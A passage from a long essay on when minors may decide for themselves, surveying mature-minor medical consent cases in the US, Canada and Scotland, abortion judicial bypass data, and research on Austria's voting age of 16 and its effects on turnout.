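Except in an emergency, a doctor who treated a minor without a parent's consent committed battery under common law (the law that judges develop through their decisions), even if the treatment went well. An Ohio judge explained in 1956 that the rule protected parents, who would have to support a child whom surgery left worse off, and had little to do with whether minors could understand an operation.

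The facts of *Younts Ex Rel. Johnson v. St. Francis Hospital & School of Nursing*, which the Kansas Supreme Court decided in 1970, hardly tested that rule. In January 1965 Nancy Younts, who was 17, lost the tip of a finger in a door hinge at the hospital where her mother had just had major surgery. Her mother was still groggy from the anesthetic. Her father lived 200 miles away, and nobody had his address available. After the family doctor approved the plan by telephone, a surgeon repaired the finger with a small skin graft from her forearm. Her mother later sued on her behalf, arguing that nobody had validly consented. The court held that Nancy's own consent was enough because she was old and mature enough to understand the procedure. It might have reached the same result simply because no parent was available.

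The judges relied on older cases, including *Bonner v. Moran* (1941), in which a 15-year-old had given skin for another patient's grafts and spent two months in the hospital. That court required a parent's consent, largely because the operation did not benefit the boy, but it recognized an exception for a minor who was close to maturity and understood what he was agreeing to. The liberationists' books therefore cannot have inspired the American doctrine, which began decades earlier.

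The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted the doctrine in *Cardwell v. Bechtol* (1987). Sandra Cardwell was 17 years and 7 months old when she left school early to see a doctor about a sore throat. On impulse, she then went to an osteopath who had treated her father's back. He manipulated her neck, spine and legs for about fifteen minutes, and she paid him $25 with one of the signed blank checks her father let her carry. By the time she got home, she could not walk unaided. Surgeons operated on a herniated disc three days later, and at the trial she still lacked full sensation and bowel control.

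She and her parents sued the osteopath for battery. The judges ruled for him and adopted presumptions by age from an old common-law scheme called the Rule of Sevens:

- Under 7, a child has no capacity to consent.
- From 7 up to 14, the law presumes that a child lacks capacity, but evidence can show otherwise.
- From 14 up to 18, the law presumes that a minor has capacity, but evidence can show otherwise.

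A jury then considers the minor's experience, education, judgment and behavior, along with the risks of the treatment. The scheme combines an age line with a competence test, since age determines what each side has to prove. A jury may decide years later that a patient lacked capacity, making the doctor liable for battery, so a cautious doctor will still telephone a parent.

Both girls, Younts and Cardwell, were on the side arguing that a 17-year-old's consent was not enough, while the hospital and the osteopath argued that it was. Like *Gillick*, these cases gave minors the power to decide mainly by protecting the people who treated them.

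E.G., a 17-year-old Jehovah's Witness in Illinois, wanted to decide for herself whether to have blood transfusions. She had leukemia and would probably have died within a month without them. With transfusions and chemotherapy, about 80 percent of such patients went into remission, though only 20 to 25 percent survived long term. A psychiatrist judged her to be as mature as someone of 18 to 21. The trial judge also called her mature but appointed a guardian to consent for her, and she received the blood. She told the court that it seemed as if everything she believed in "was just being disregarded."

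In *In re E.G.* (1989), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a mature minor may refuse treatment as well as consent to it. The minor must prove her maturity to a judge by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Even then, the judge must weigh her right against the state's interests in preserving life, preventing suicide, protecting other people and maintaining the ethics of the medical profession. E.G. had turned 18 in 1987, so the ruling came too late to affect her treatment. A dissenting judge objected that the precedents concerned minors who accepted care, and that refusing it could amount to taking one's own life. English judges soon drew a similar distinction between consent and refusal.

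The majority chiefly meant parents when it referred to "other people". E.G.'s mother supported her refusal, but if she had opposed it, the court would have weighed that opposition heavily against E.G. Minors whose parents oppose their refusal of life-saving treatment therefore have the weakest right to refuse, even though they need that right most.

Connecticut's judges were more suspicious of agreement between parent and child. Cassandra C., aged 17, had Hodgkin's lymphoma, which is usually curable if treated promptly and otherwise fatal. In November 2014 she told a judge that she would start chemotherapy the next day if she could go home. She had two treatments, ran away for several days, and then told her doctor that she had never intended to start. The Connecticut Supreme Court ruled in *In re Cassandra C.* (2015) that the law presumes minors incompetent to make medical decisions and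 that Cassandra had to prove otherwise. Citing her deception and her reluctance to hold opinions that her mother did not share, the court found that she was not mature "under any standard," so it left open whether Connecticut should adopt the mature-minor doctrine. WSHU's *Conn. High Court Rules Against Teen Refusing Cancer Treatment* (2015) wrongly reported that the court had rejected the doctrine.

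Cassandra's lawyers complained that her doctor had treated her refusal as proof that she was incompetent to refuse. The judges replied that turning down the only treatment that could save her, merely because she had a right to, was evidence of immaturity. This reasoning does not answer the complaint, because under it a minor could almost never show that she was mature enough to refuse. But there was other strong evidence that Cassandra was immature. She planned to reconsider when she felt sick, although doctors had told her that waiting could make the cancer resistant to treatment.

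Estimates vary on how many states recognize the doctrine. A law professor quoted by WSHU counted six that had allowed minors to consent to or refuse treatment, while JURIST's *Connecticut Supreme Court rules 17-year-old cannot refuse chemotherapy* (2015) gave 17. The difference may depend on whether the count includes statutes and lower-court rulings. By either count, most states had not adopted the doctrine.

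### Statutes for named services

American legislatures more often let minors consent to particular services. In Illinois at the time of *E.G.*, anyone aged 12 or over could seek treatment for venereal disease, alcoholism or drug addiction. The Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes lists separate provisions for venereal disease and drug treatment. These statutes do not require anyone to assess the patient's maturity. The Tennessee judges pointed out that some of their state's statutes could apply to a child of eight, or even one, although in practice older minors use them. Such statutes are public health measures, like the Washington statutes Hafen described.

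Kansas also has a wider rule. Since July 1969, minors of 16 and over have been able to consent to any hospital, medical or surgical treatment when no parent is immediately available (Kansas Legislature, *Consent by minor 16 or over to hospital, medical or surgical treatment*, 2023). If Nancy Younts had injured her finger four and a half years later, the statute would have covered her treatment and nobody would have had to assess her maturity.

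Judges have drawn opposite conclusions from statutes that list exceptions to the rule that patients must be 18 to consent to treatment. Judges in Illinois took the exceptions as evidence that legislators did not regard 18 as an absolute barrier, and judges in Tennessee concluded that the statutes did not prevent courts from recognizing a wider exception. Judges in Connecticut reasoned that legislators confirmed the general rule by listing exceptions to it.

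### Canada's sliding scale

In Canada the main question was whether a province could set different rules for patients under 16. Under Manitoba's child-protection statute, a court may not order treatment for a patient of 16 or over who refuses it, unless the patient cannot understand the decision or its consequences. For a younger child, the court may order any treatment it considers in the child's best interests.

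A.C., a Jehovah's Witness with Crohn's disease, was 14 years and 10 months old when doctors admitted her with internal bleeding. Some months earlier she had signed a directive refusing blood in any circumstances. Child-protection officials took charge of her and obtained an order for transfusions. According to *The Supreme Court of Canada's Decision in A.C. v. Manitoba* (2010), the judge who made the order assumed she had capacity without assessing her maturity. She and her parents argued that the statute violated her constitutional rights to liberty, equality and religious freedom, because it gave a 14-year-old no chance to prove that she was mature.

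In the Supreme Court of Canada's *A.C. v. Manitoba (Director of Child and Family Services)* (2009), Justice Rosalie Abella and three colleagues upheld the statute by reinterpreting "best interests" as a sliding scale. A judge must give more weight to a child's views the more mature she is, and must examine her maturity more closely when the likely consequences are graver. A 14-year-old would need much stronger evidence of maturity to refuse blood during a hemorrhage than to decline a cream for acne.

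Besides the child's understanding, Abella asked judges to consider whether her views are stable and reflect her deepest values, how far family and community influence them, and whether illness or emotional difficulties affect her judgment. Adults who know her may give evidence. Two other judges also upheld the statute, but thought the line at 16 was reasonable as it stood. Justice Ian Binnie dissented because a child under 16 could prove that she was fully mature and still be overruled.

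Lawyers disagree about who has the final say under Abella's approach. Lawyers for X, the 15-year-old with sickle cell disease in the English case, cited *A.C.* as authority that a mature child's decision is final. Sir James Munby read it differently and concluded that "the court always has the last word." Abella's opinion partly supports both readings. She wrote that a judge who finds the necessary maturity ought to respect the child's views, but also that the state keeps an overarching power because maturity is so hard to define and identify. Since the judge also decides how much maturity a decision requires, a court can usually avoid overriding a mature child by finding that she is not mature enough. The judge must still explain that finding with evidence about her, which the judge who ordered A.C.'s transfusions did not do.

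### Section 2(4) in Scotland

In Scotland, section 2(4) of the Age of Legal Capacity (Scotland) Act 1991 allows a person under 16 to consent to any surgical, medical or dental treatment if a doctor attending them thinks they are "capable of understanding the nature and possible consequences" of it. Gaw describes this as a more formal version of the Gillick principle. The subsection does not include Lord Fraser's conditions, so a doctor need not first try to persuade a girl to tell her parents. At 16 a person gains full legal capacity.

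The subsection mentions consent but not refusal. The English argument for treating the two alike applies here too, and later legislation supports it. When a children's hearing, a Scottish tribunal for children in need of care, arranges treatment for a capable child, section 186 of the *Children's Hearings (Scotland) Act 2011* allows it only if the child consents. The Scottish Government's *Children's hearings training resource manual* describes the 1991 rule as a capacity to "consent to (or refuse)" treatment.

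No Scottish court had published a decision on the point until the Court of Session's *Petition of a Scottish Health Board* (2025). A 14-year-old Jehovah's Witness was due to have a planned procedure that would involve some blood loss, though patients very rarely needed a transfusion. She accepted some products made from blood but refused transfusions, even to save her life, and her doctors considered her capable of deciding this. The judge, Lady Tait, agreed that capacity to consent includes capacity to refuse, but still allowed doctors to give blood for up to 14 days after the procedure if needed to prevent serious harm. She held that a court must give more weight to a child's views as the child matures, but that the views of a child under 16 are "never" decisive. She adopted the approach the English Court of Appeal took in its 2021 cases.

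No party opposed the order. The lawyer appointed to report on the girl's views and interests recommended it, and the girl expected the court to grant it and asked only that a transfusion be a last resort. Lady Tait therefore heard no serious argument against her power to make the order. The main Scottish precedent allowed the court to authorize treatment for people who lacked capacity, but the 1991 Act gave this girl capacity, so a future opponent could argue that Parliament had left the court no decision to make.

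In the Scottish edition of a February 2026 report by 39 Essex Chambers, the solicitor Adrian Ward asked whether the outcome would have been different for a patient of 17 or 19, and what evidence would justify the difference. According to Law & Religion UK's *Scotland* (2026), another judge, Lord Braid, cited Lady Tait's summary of the law in August 2026 when he ruled on treatment for three children of Jehovah's Witnesses. None of the three had capacity, so the case did not test her conclusion about children who have it.

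Once a patient turns 16, neither parents nor courts can overrule them if they are capable, according to *Consent*, Medical Protection's guidance for doctors. A Scottish patient can therefore make a binding refusal two years earlier than an English one. Hilary Steele, a lawyer who contributed to the same February report, thinks this leaves 16- and 17-year-olds with too little protection. She proposes a narrow statute that would keep autonomy as the default but let a specialist court or tribunal intervene quickly in high-risk cases. She cites the Scottish Sentencing Council, which accepts that people continue to mature into their mid-twenties.

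That evidence does not fit Steele's proposal well. The council was concerned with impulsiveness, peer pressure and risk-taking among offenders, while many refusals of treatment follow weeks of discussion. The same evidence would also justify overruling a 20-year-old, which Steele does not propose. Her stronger argument is that nothing suggests 16-year-olds in Scotland are more capable than those in England. This means one of the two countries has probably set the wrong threshold, but it doesn't show which one.

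### Judicial bypass

Most assessments of a minor's competence take place in a doctor's office and leave no public record. Judicial bypass, a US procedure in which a judge may allow a minor to have an abortion without a parent's consent, produced thousands of recorded decisions.

The procedure comes from *Bellotti v. Baird* (1979). Massachusetts had required an unmarried minor to obtain both parents' consent, or a judge's if they refused. The US Supreme Court struck the law down by eight votes to one. In the leading opinion, Justice Lewis Powell wrote for four justices that a state requiring parental consent must let a minor go straight to a judge without telling her parents first. She can succeed in either of two ways:

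1. She shows that she is mature and well informed enough to decide for herself.
2. If she cannot show that, the judge finds that an abortion would be in her best interests.

The process must also be confidential and quick enough for her to have the abortion if she succeeds. Four other justices agreed that the law was unconstitutional but did not endorse this procedure. Justice John Paul Stevens objected that it would give a judge a veto over a very private decision.

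Massachusetts brought in a new law along these lines in April 1981. Robert Mnookin, a law professor, described its early results in *In the Interest of Children* (1985). Minors filed about 1,300 petitions in roughly the first two years. Judges found about nine in ten applicants mature and approved all but a handful of the other petitions on best-interests grounds. Minnesota's results were similar. Of the 3,573 petitions its courts received between August 1981 and March 1986, applicants withdrew six and judges denied nine, according to the Supreme Court's opinions in *Hodgson v. Minnesota* (1990).

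Near-universal approval could mean that almost all the applicants were mature. This is plausible, since most minors who seek abortions are 16 or 17, when unhurried reasoning is close to its adult level. The figures also include only girls who managed to find out that the court procedure exists, contact a lawyer and get to a courthouse, often during school hours, so applicants may be unusually capable for their age.

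Many Massachusetts girls avoided the courts by leaving the state. In *Parental Consent for Abortion* (1986), Virginia Cartoof and Lorraine Klerman estimated that 90 to 95 minors a month left the state for abortions because of the law, about a third of all Massachusetts minors who had abortions. The girls who petitioned the courts were therefore only some of those who did not want to involve their parents.

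The test itself may also explain why judges refused so few girls. A judge who finds a girl too immature to decide about an abortion must then ask whether having one is in her interests. To refuse, the judge has to conclude that a girl too immature to make the decision would be better off continuing the pregnancy, which most judges were evidently unwilling to do.

Later figures from Texas suggest that rules and judges also affect the results. In 2016 a new law required applicants there to prove their case by clear and convincing evidence, the standard that Illinois had set in *E.G.* *Denials of Judicial Bypass Petitions for Abortion in Texas* (Amanda Stevenson, Kate Coleman-Minahan and Susan Hays, 2020) found that the share of petitions denied rose from about 3 percent in 2015 to about 10 percent in 2016. It is unlikely that applicants became that much less mature in a year. In Florida, judges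 denied more than one petition in eight in 2020 and 2021, according to Human Rights Watch's *Access Denied* (2023). One Florida judge turned down a 17-year-old partly because of her school grades, and an appeal court reversed him in 2022.

Most applicants were probably mature, but the approval rate is poor evidence of that because the rate depends heavily on who applies and what they have to prove. No study compared the judges' findings with an independent assessment of the same girls, so nobody knows how many mature applicants judges turned away or how many immature ones they approved.

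The hearings delayed abortions. In *Massachusetts' Parental Consent Law and Procedural Timing Among Adolescents Undergoing Abortion* (2019), Elizabeth Janiak and colleagues studied 2,026 abortions among minors between 2010 and 2016, 23 percent of them after a judicial bypass. Minors who went to court waited an average of 14.8 days between first calling the clinic and having the abortion, compared with 8.6 days for those who had a parent's consent. The gap was about five days after adjusting for differences between the groups. Minors who went to court were also more likely to become ineligible for a medication abortion while they waited. In December 2020 Massachusetts stopped requiring 16- and 17-year-olds to have consent from a parent or a court.

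Caitlin Myers and Daniel Ladd (2020), in *Did Parental Involvement Laws Grow Teeth?*, found that these laws, most of which include a judicial bypass, did not increase teenage births in the 1980s but raised them by an average of about 3 percent in later decades. By then more states had passed such laws, so a minor who wanted to avoid telling a parent or a judge had to travel much farther. The change suggests that the laws harmed few girls at first partly because girls could leave the state, and not because the courts worked well for them.

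The U.S. Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), which removed the constitutional basis for judicial bypass. States may now ban abortion for both adults and minors, and many have. In August 2024 Montana's supreme court struck down a parental consent law under the state constitution, but in May 2025 a Florida appeals court held that the state's bypass procedure violated parents' constitutional rights.

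### State reversals since 2023

Several states have also reduced minors' power to consent to other kinds of care. Tennessee's dispute began over COVID-19 vaccines in 2021, when the state's top vaccination official, Michelle Fiscus, sent doctors a summary of the *Cardwell* rule, which let them vaccinate some patients aged 14 and over without asking a parent. Legislators objected, and the state dismissed her that July. In May 2023 Tennessee enacted the Mature Minor Doctrine Clarification Act, which, despite its name, covered only vaccination. It requires a parent's consent before anyone vaccinates a minor, and written consent for a COVID-19 vaccine. A broader parental-rights statute, in force since July 2024, requires a parent's consent for most other treatment of minors, with exceptions such as emergencies.

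An Idaho law that took effect on July 1, 2024, requires health care providers to get a parent's consent before giving a minor almost any service. The main exceptions are medical emergencies, court orders and cases where a parent has given general consent in advance. The law also gives parents access to their children's medical records.

Alabama had given minors more freedom than almost any other state. From 1971, anyone aged 14 or over could consent to medical, dental or mental health care without proving maturity. On October 1, 2025, the state raised that age to 16, so 14- and 15-year-olds lost their general power to consent, however capable they were. A separate rule still lets younger minors consent to care for pregnancy, sexually transmitted infections, and drug or alcohol problems. The new age limit is still more generous than in most states, and it is close to the one Icenogle and colleagues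 suggested for unhurried decisions.

The evidence on how such changes affect care comes mainly from sexual health services. Diane Reddy, Raymond Fleming and Carolyne Swain (2002), in *Effect of Mandatory Parental Notification on Adolescent Girls' Use of Sexual Health Care Services*, asked 950 girls under 18 at Planned Parenthood clinics in Wisconsin what they would do if the clinics had to tell their parents that they were seeking prescription contraceptives. Fifty-nine percent said they would stop using some or all of the services, or would delay testing or treatment for infections. Survey answers do not always predict behaviour, and these girls had already chosen a confidential clinic. But attendance at English clinics fell during the Gillick litigation, which suggests that the answers are right about the direction of the effect, if not its size.

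## Voting at sixteen in Austria

Since 2007 every Austrian citizen aged 16 or over has been able to vote in all elections and referendums, from the municipal council to the European Parliament. The right depends on age, so no parent or judge can set aside a 16-year-old's vote, whereas English courts can overrule a 16-year-old's decision about medical treatment. Candidates must still be at least 18, or 35 for the presidency.

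### The 2007 reform

Austria's voting age rose from 20 in the constitution of 1920 to 21 in 1929, then fell to 20 in 1949, 19 in 1968 and 18 in 1992 (Gelles, *Teen Voters*, 2018). The states began the next reduction. Burgenland and Carinthia let 16-year-olds vote in municipal elections from 2002, Vienna from 2003, and Salzburg and Styria from 2004. In 2005, 16-year-olds in Burgenland and Vienna also voted for their state legislatures.

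The national change came from a coalition bargain. The Social Democrats, the Greens and some youth organizations wanted a voting age of 16 for all elections. After the 2006 election the Social Democrats formed a government with the conservative People's Party, which wanted postal voting. The two parties agreed to both measures, which commentators at the time saw as a trade, according to Zeglovits's *Voting at 16* (2026). The same package lengthened the term of parliament's lower house from four years to five and lowered the minimum age for most candidates from 19 to 18.

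In a 2007 poll, most voters opposed the lower voting age, and 14- to 17-year-olds were evenly divided. Zeglovits calls the reform a top-down process but does not count that against it, arguing that women might still not have the vote if it had required the approval of a majority of men.

Supporters argued that teenagers were becoming independent earlier, that voting would interest them in politics, and that they had a stake in decisions about schools and jobs. The last argument is close to Holt's case for children's votes, although Holt wanted no age limit and the Austrian parties lowered the voting age by only two years. Opponents replied that few teenagers cared about politics, that they would stay home on election day, and that those who did vote would choose extremists or what Austrians call "joke parties."

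The government expected the reform to add 140,000 to 200,000 voters, roughly 2 to 3 percent of the electorate. Schools helped prepare young people to vote. Civic education became an eighth-grade subject, for pupils aged 13 and 14, and a large campaign before the 2008 national election brought political projects and mock elections into schools. This preparation makes the Austrian evidence harder to interpret, because young people's behavior after 2007 may reflect the right to vote, the lessons, or the novelty of both.

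### Franklin's case against starting at eighteen

Many researchers approached the Austrian reform with a theory from a 2004 book on voter turnout by the political scientist Mark Franklin. Franklin argued that 18 is about the worst age to give people the vote, because in the next few years they leave school, move away from their parents, look for work and start relationships, and have little attention left for elections. Since national elections come only every four or five years, people who gain the vote at 18 are on average 20 or 21 at their first one. Franklin also held that voting is a habit, so those who skip their first election are likely to skip later ones. On this view, many democracies lowered their turnout when they cut the voting age from 21 to 18 in the 1960s and 1970s. Returning to 21 was politically impossible, so Franklin favored lowering the voting age further, to an age when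 most people still live at home and go to school.

Austria's package also lengthened the parliamentary term from four years to five, which worked against this reasoning. With a voting age of 16, people are on average about 18 and a half at their first parliamentary election, compared with about 18 under a four-year term. But state, municipal, presidential and European elections give many of them an earlier chance to vote.

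Researchers had also noticed a first-time voting boost: people are more likely to vote in their first election than in the next one or two. In countries with a voting age of 18, turnout is usually higher at 18 and 19 than at 20 and 21. Franklin's theory implies that the boost should be even larger at 16 and 17.

### Turnout in Vienna and Krems

Zeglovits and Aichholzer (2014), in *Are People More Inclined to Vote at 16 than at 18?*, tested this with electoral lists, which record whether each eligible person voted. These lists are much better evidence than surveys, in which people often claim to have voted when they did not. Austria does not release them for national elections, but the researchers got access to the lists for the 2010 election in Vienna and the 2012 election in Krems, a small city in Lower Austria. In Vienna they sampled 5,411 people aged about 16 to 25 from 59 polling stations.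 In Krems they included all 3,304 eligible people in nearly the same age range.

| Election | Turnout at 16–17 | Turnout at 18–20 | Turnout at all ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna, 2010 | 64.2% | 56.3% | 67.6% |
| Krems, 2012 | 56.3% | 46.3% | 62.6% |

The youngest voters had higher turnout than those slightly older, by 8 percentage points in Vienna and 10 in Krems. In Vienna turnout fell almost steadily from age 16 to 20, while in Krems it was about the same from 16 to 18 and then dropped sharply at 19. The prediction that 16- and 17-year-olds would stay at home was wrong in these elections, although they voted somewhat less than the electorate as a whole.

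The figures count everyone who registered for an absentee ballot as having voted. This slightly overstates turnout, since only about 80 percent of those who registered in Vienna returned their ballot. Under a stricter assumption, the estimates fall by 1.3 to 2.5 points depending on the year of birth, too little to remove a gap of 8 points.

The gap is harder to interpret. Zeglovits and Aichholzer describe both age groups as first-time voters, but the older group was new only to that type of election. Most 18- to 20-year-olds in Vienna in 2010 had been old enough to vote in the 2008 national election, and most of those in Krems could have voted for president in 2010. The gap may therefore reflect both the advantage of still being at home and in school, which Franklin predicted, and the ordinary drop in turnout after a person's first election. The lists contain no information about family,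 school or work that would help to separate the two effects.

Turnout followed the same pattern in Norway, where some municipalities let 16-year-olds vote in a 2011 trial. Those municipalities had volunteered and were unusually active in youth politics, so the Austrian results are the better guide to an ordinary election.

### The 2009 survey

A survey taken before the 2009 European Parliament election seems to contradict the lists. In *Voting at 16*, Wagner, Johann and Kritzinger (2012) analyzed interviews with 805 Austrians, 263 of them aged 16 to 25. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how certain they were to vote. The average was 5.91 for people under 18, 6.24 for those aged 18 to 21, 6.98 for those aged 22 to 25 and 7.38 for those over 30.

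These results could differ from those in Vienna and Krems for several reasons. People do not always do what they say they will, and a 16-year-old who has never voted may find it especially hard to predict whether they will. A parent or teacher may also persuade an undecided teenager to vote in the last week. The elections were different too, since only 46 percent of Austrians voted in the European election. The sample was also small, with 263 people across a ten-year age range, so a difference of a third of a point between two groups could easily be due to chance.

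That difference also depends on which factors the researchers adjust for. After they allowed for education, sex, migration background and rural or urban residence, 16- and 17-year-olds were about 1.0 point below people over 30, while 18- to 21-year-olds were about 1.6 points below. This reversed the order of the two younger groups, probably because 16-year-olds have had less time to gain qualifications. After further adjustments, including one for trust in institutions, the two groups were almost level. The survey therefore supports the claim that teenagers were less certain to vote than people over 30, but provides little evidence on whether they were less certain than 20-year-olds.

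Wagner and colleagues were more interested in why young people might not vote. Critics had argued that 16-year-olds lack the motivation and ability to take part in politics. The under-18s had the second-highest average interest in politics, measured with eight questions, of the four age groups up to 30. They were as willing as other people to contact a politician or collect signatures, and especially willing to join a demonstration. They also trusted political institutions more than the average Austrian.

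Under-18s did somewhat worse on political knowledge than the other young groups, but only the difference from 22- to 25-year-olds was statistically significant. The survey measured knowledge with a single task, placing the Social Democrats to the left of the People's Party and two far-right parties. This is a limited measure of political knowledge, so the critics' concern about it remains largely untested.

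The researchers checked whether political interest, knowledge and willingness to take part in other ways could account for young people's lower intention to vote. Adjusting for all three cut the gap between 18- to 21-year-olds and people over 30 roughly in half. The gap for under-18s hardly changed, falling from 1.24 points to 1.10, and the survey did not identify what else made them less certain to vote.

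### Whether votes matched views

A teenager who is keen to vote may still choose a party that does not share her views. To measure how well respondents' choices matched their views, Wagner and colleagues asked them to place themselves and the party they intended to vote for on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). A smaller distance between the two numbers means a better match. For example, someone who puts herself at 3 and her party at 5 has a distance of 2.

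Voters may think a party they like is closer to their own views than it is, which would make their choice look better than it is. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation using positions that political scientists had assigned to the parties. Because this was a European election, they also made both comparisons on European integration. None of the four measures showed a significant difference between age groups. The youngest voters were very slightly further from their parties on the left-right scale and, if anything, closer on Europe.

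These results count against the claim that 16-year-olds vote at random, since random choices would produce much larger distances. However, the sample is too small to rule out a modest difference between young and older voters in how well they match their parties. The measure also doesn't test whether views are well informed, so a voter of any age with badly informed opinions gets an excellent score by choosing a party that shares them. Austria lets badly informed adults vote, so holding teenagers to a higher standard would need a separate justification.

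Later findings were similar. Aichholzer and Kritzinger (2019) reviewed a decade of Austrian evidence in *Voting at 16 in Practice* and found that 16- and 17-year-olds were somewhat less interested in politics than older voters and less confident in their ability to take part, but followed campaigns as closely as other young voters. The gap in confidence had disappeared by 2017, according to Zeglovits. Research from the first years of the reform found that after teenagers gained the vote, parents had less influence on their political interest and schools had more. This weakens the objection that lowering the voting age simply gives parents extra votes, although influence over political interest differs from influence over party choice.

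### The habit effect

Franklin's theory predicts good turnout among 16-year-olds and also a habit effect, meaning that being able to vote earlier makes a person more likely to vote years later. If this effect exists, lowering the voting age could gradually raise turnout across the whole electorate.

Researchers test this with regression discontinuity, a method that compares people born just before and just after an eligibility cut-off. Comparing all early and late voters cannot establish it, because they belong to different generations and may differ in many other ways. An Austrian who turned 16 a week before the 2008 national election could vote in it, while one who turned 16 a week later had to wait until the next national election, in 2013, and was by then almost 21. People on either side of the cut-off should not otherwise differ on average, since parents do not time births around an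 election sixteen years away. If the slightly older group votes more in later elections, being able to vote in 2008 is the likely cause.

Two weeks of birthdays would include too few people, so researchers use a wider range and allow for the gradual effect of age. Leininger, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Coming of voting age*, a study of young Germans, give the usual equation:

*y* = β₀ + τ*D* + β₁*x* + β₂*Dx* + ε

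Here *y* is the outcome, such as how likely someone is to vote, and *x* is a person's age in days relative to the cut-off, which is negative for those who are too young. *D* is 1 for eligible people and 0 for everyone else, and ε covers everything the equation leaves out. The terms β₁ and β₂ let the outcome change gradually with age, at a different rate on each side of the cut-off. The main estimate is τ, the size of any sudden jump at the cut-off, where age is practically the same and only eligibility changes.

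Laura Bronner and David Ifkovits applied this method to Austria in 2019 and reported that being eligible in 2008 seemed to make people much more likely to vote at the next national election. Cowley, in *The professor will see you now*, a column for British politicians, puts the difference at about 28 percent. He describes the outcome as turnout, but according to TU Dortmund's *Article in Electoral Studies published*, it was people's stated intention to vote. Cowley, a political scientist who doubts most of the arguments for votes at 16, wrote that this finding had given him pause.

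Elisabeth Graf and other researchers could not reproduce the result, so they contacted the original authors. An error in the computer code had garbled the respondents' birth dates. This was a serious error because the method uses birth dates to determine which group each person belongs to and how far they are from the cut-off. With wrong dates, the analysis no longer compared people who were alike in everything except eligibility, so a gap between the groups could reflect some other difference or chance. Once the researchers corrected the dates, the effect disappeared.

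Bronner and Ifkovits acknowledged the error, and the journal published a correction. Bronner also co-authored the new study, published in 2024. Graf and her colleagues repeated the original analysis and added more respondents, later elections and other outcomes, such as political knowledge. They did not find sufficient evidence that earlier eligibility affected turnout or anything else they measured, in the short or long term. Kritzinger and Graf describe the long-term part of this work in *Reconsidering causal effects of voting with 16*. It used an online panel whose members reported whether they had voted in 2013, 2017 and 2019. People who had just qualified in 2008 were not significantly more likely to have voted in any of those elections.

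This does not prove that the habit effect is zero. Suppose 200 people on each side of the cut-off answer a survey and about 80 percent of them vote. Even a simple comparison of the two groups would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. A real effect of 4 points would matter a great deal in a national election, but a survey of that size would usually miss it. Panel members also had to remember what they did in 2013, and some will have remembered wrongly.

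The comparison also has two weaknesses specific to Austria. Those who narrowly missed the 2008 election could vote before 2013, in the European election of 2009 and the presidential election of 2010. If voting at 16 creates a habit, many of them could have acquired it too. Also, 2013 was their first national election, so a first-time voting boost may have raised their turnout and hidden a habit effect in the other group. The second problem does not apply to 2017 and 2019, when there was still no significant difference in turnout.

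Better evidence comes from the United Kingdom, though it concerns a voting age of 18. In *Long-run effects of earlier voting eligibility on turnout and political involvement*, Jessen, Kuehnle and Wagner (2024) used surveys that follow the same people over time, covering more than 90,000 respondents and the seven general elections from 1992 to 2017. They compared people who turned 18 just before an election with those who turned 18 just after it, and followed both groups for 15 to 30 years. They report in *Does the age of first vote affect future voting and political attitudes?*, on The Journal of Politics blog, that people who could vote earlier became more interested in politics for a time, but the difference was gone by the next election, and they were no more likely to vote then or at later elections.

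Jessen and colleagues had so much more data that they could rule out effects an Austrian survey would have missed. A supporter of Franklin could answer that 18 is the age he warned about, and that a habit might still form at 16, when school and family encourage voting. The Austrian data, unlike the British, can be used to test that possibility, and so far they do not support it. However, researchers in Scotland have reported that people who could vote at 16 went on voting in larger numbers. Jessen and colleagues suggest that earlier American studies may have found lasting effects because Americans usually have to register before they can vote, and a first election gets them through the paperwork.

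Campaigners still use the habit argument, although the evidence that once seemed to confirm it no longer does. When the British government announced plans in July 2025 to lower the voting age to 16, the Electoral Reform Society, a campaign group, argued that the change would raise turnout in the long run because people who start young make voting a habit, according to Jacobin's *Give 16-Year-Olds Something to Vote for, Not Just the Vote* (2026). Supporters of the lower age can make their case without this argument, by citing the turnout figures from Vienna and Krems or by arguing that 16-year-olds have interests that politicians should take into account.

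### Seeking information once eligible

The German study used regression discontinuity to test whether being able to vote in an election leads young people to prepare for it. This bears on an older dispute, in which Tak Wing Chan and Matthew Clayton reported in 2006 that British 16- and 17-year-olds knew less about politics than adults. They argued against giving them the vote because "too many of them would vote incompetently." But those teenagers could not vote, so they had less reason to learn about the parties.

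Leininger and colleagues surveyed more than 10,000 young people after three German state elections. The voting age was 16 in Schleswig-Holstein (2017) and Brandenburg (2019), and 18 in Saxony (2019). They took exact birth dates from the population register and compared respondents close to the cut-off in each state. In the week before the election, those just old enough to vote had talked about politics with their families on 0.7 more days than those just too young, and with friends on about 0.5 more days. They were also 17 percentage points more likely to have used a voting advice application, an online questionnaire that compares a person's opinions with the parties' positions.

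The two groups did not differ detectably in political interest or in whether they saw voting as a duty. Eligibility seems to have given teenagers a reason to act on an interest they already had. Chan and Clayton's results therefore cannot show how much British 16-year-olds would know if they could vote. The German results do not settle this either, because talking about an election and answering a questionnaire may not make anyone well informed, and the study relied on young people's own reports.

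Leininger and colleagues also suggest that the effect was stronger at 16 than at 18, but their results for individual states are too imprecise to establish this. Their results also do not confirm an earlier Austrian finding that teenagers became more interested in politics after the reform. The earlier study compared teenagers interviewed after the 2004 European election with others interviewed after the 2008 national election. National campaigns attract much more attention, so interest might have been higher in 2008 even if the voting age had stayed at 18.

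### Who gets the preparation and who gets the vote

Kritzinger and Graf found no effect of eligibility alone and proposed that researchers study civic education instead. Lowering the voting age might raise later turnout mainly among pupils who discuss politics in class. This is plausible but untested. If true, the reform's results would depend on schools.

In Austria, young people whose schools addressed the election were more interested in politics, and those with more interest were more likely to vote. But academic pupils received this preparation far more often than apprentices and others in vocational training, and those who had left education received none. Zeglovits worries that schools will make less effort now that voting at 16 is routine, and that differences in participation will begin even earlier in life. Most of the encouraging Austrian research dates from the first decade after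 the reform, when the effort was greatest.

A growing number of young people in Austria cannot vote because they are not citizens. Austria grants citizenship mainly by descent, and 42 percent of Vienna's 16- to 24-year-olds do not have it. Their exclusion may also discourage those who can vote, because turnout tends to be low among people surrounded by others who cannot. An election is a less natural topic of conversation in a class where half the pupils cannot vote. The Viennese turnout figure of 64.2 percent counts only citizens, so it does not measure the share of all the city's 16- and 17-year-olds who voted.

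### How young Austrians voted

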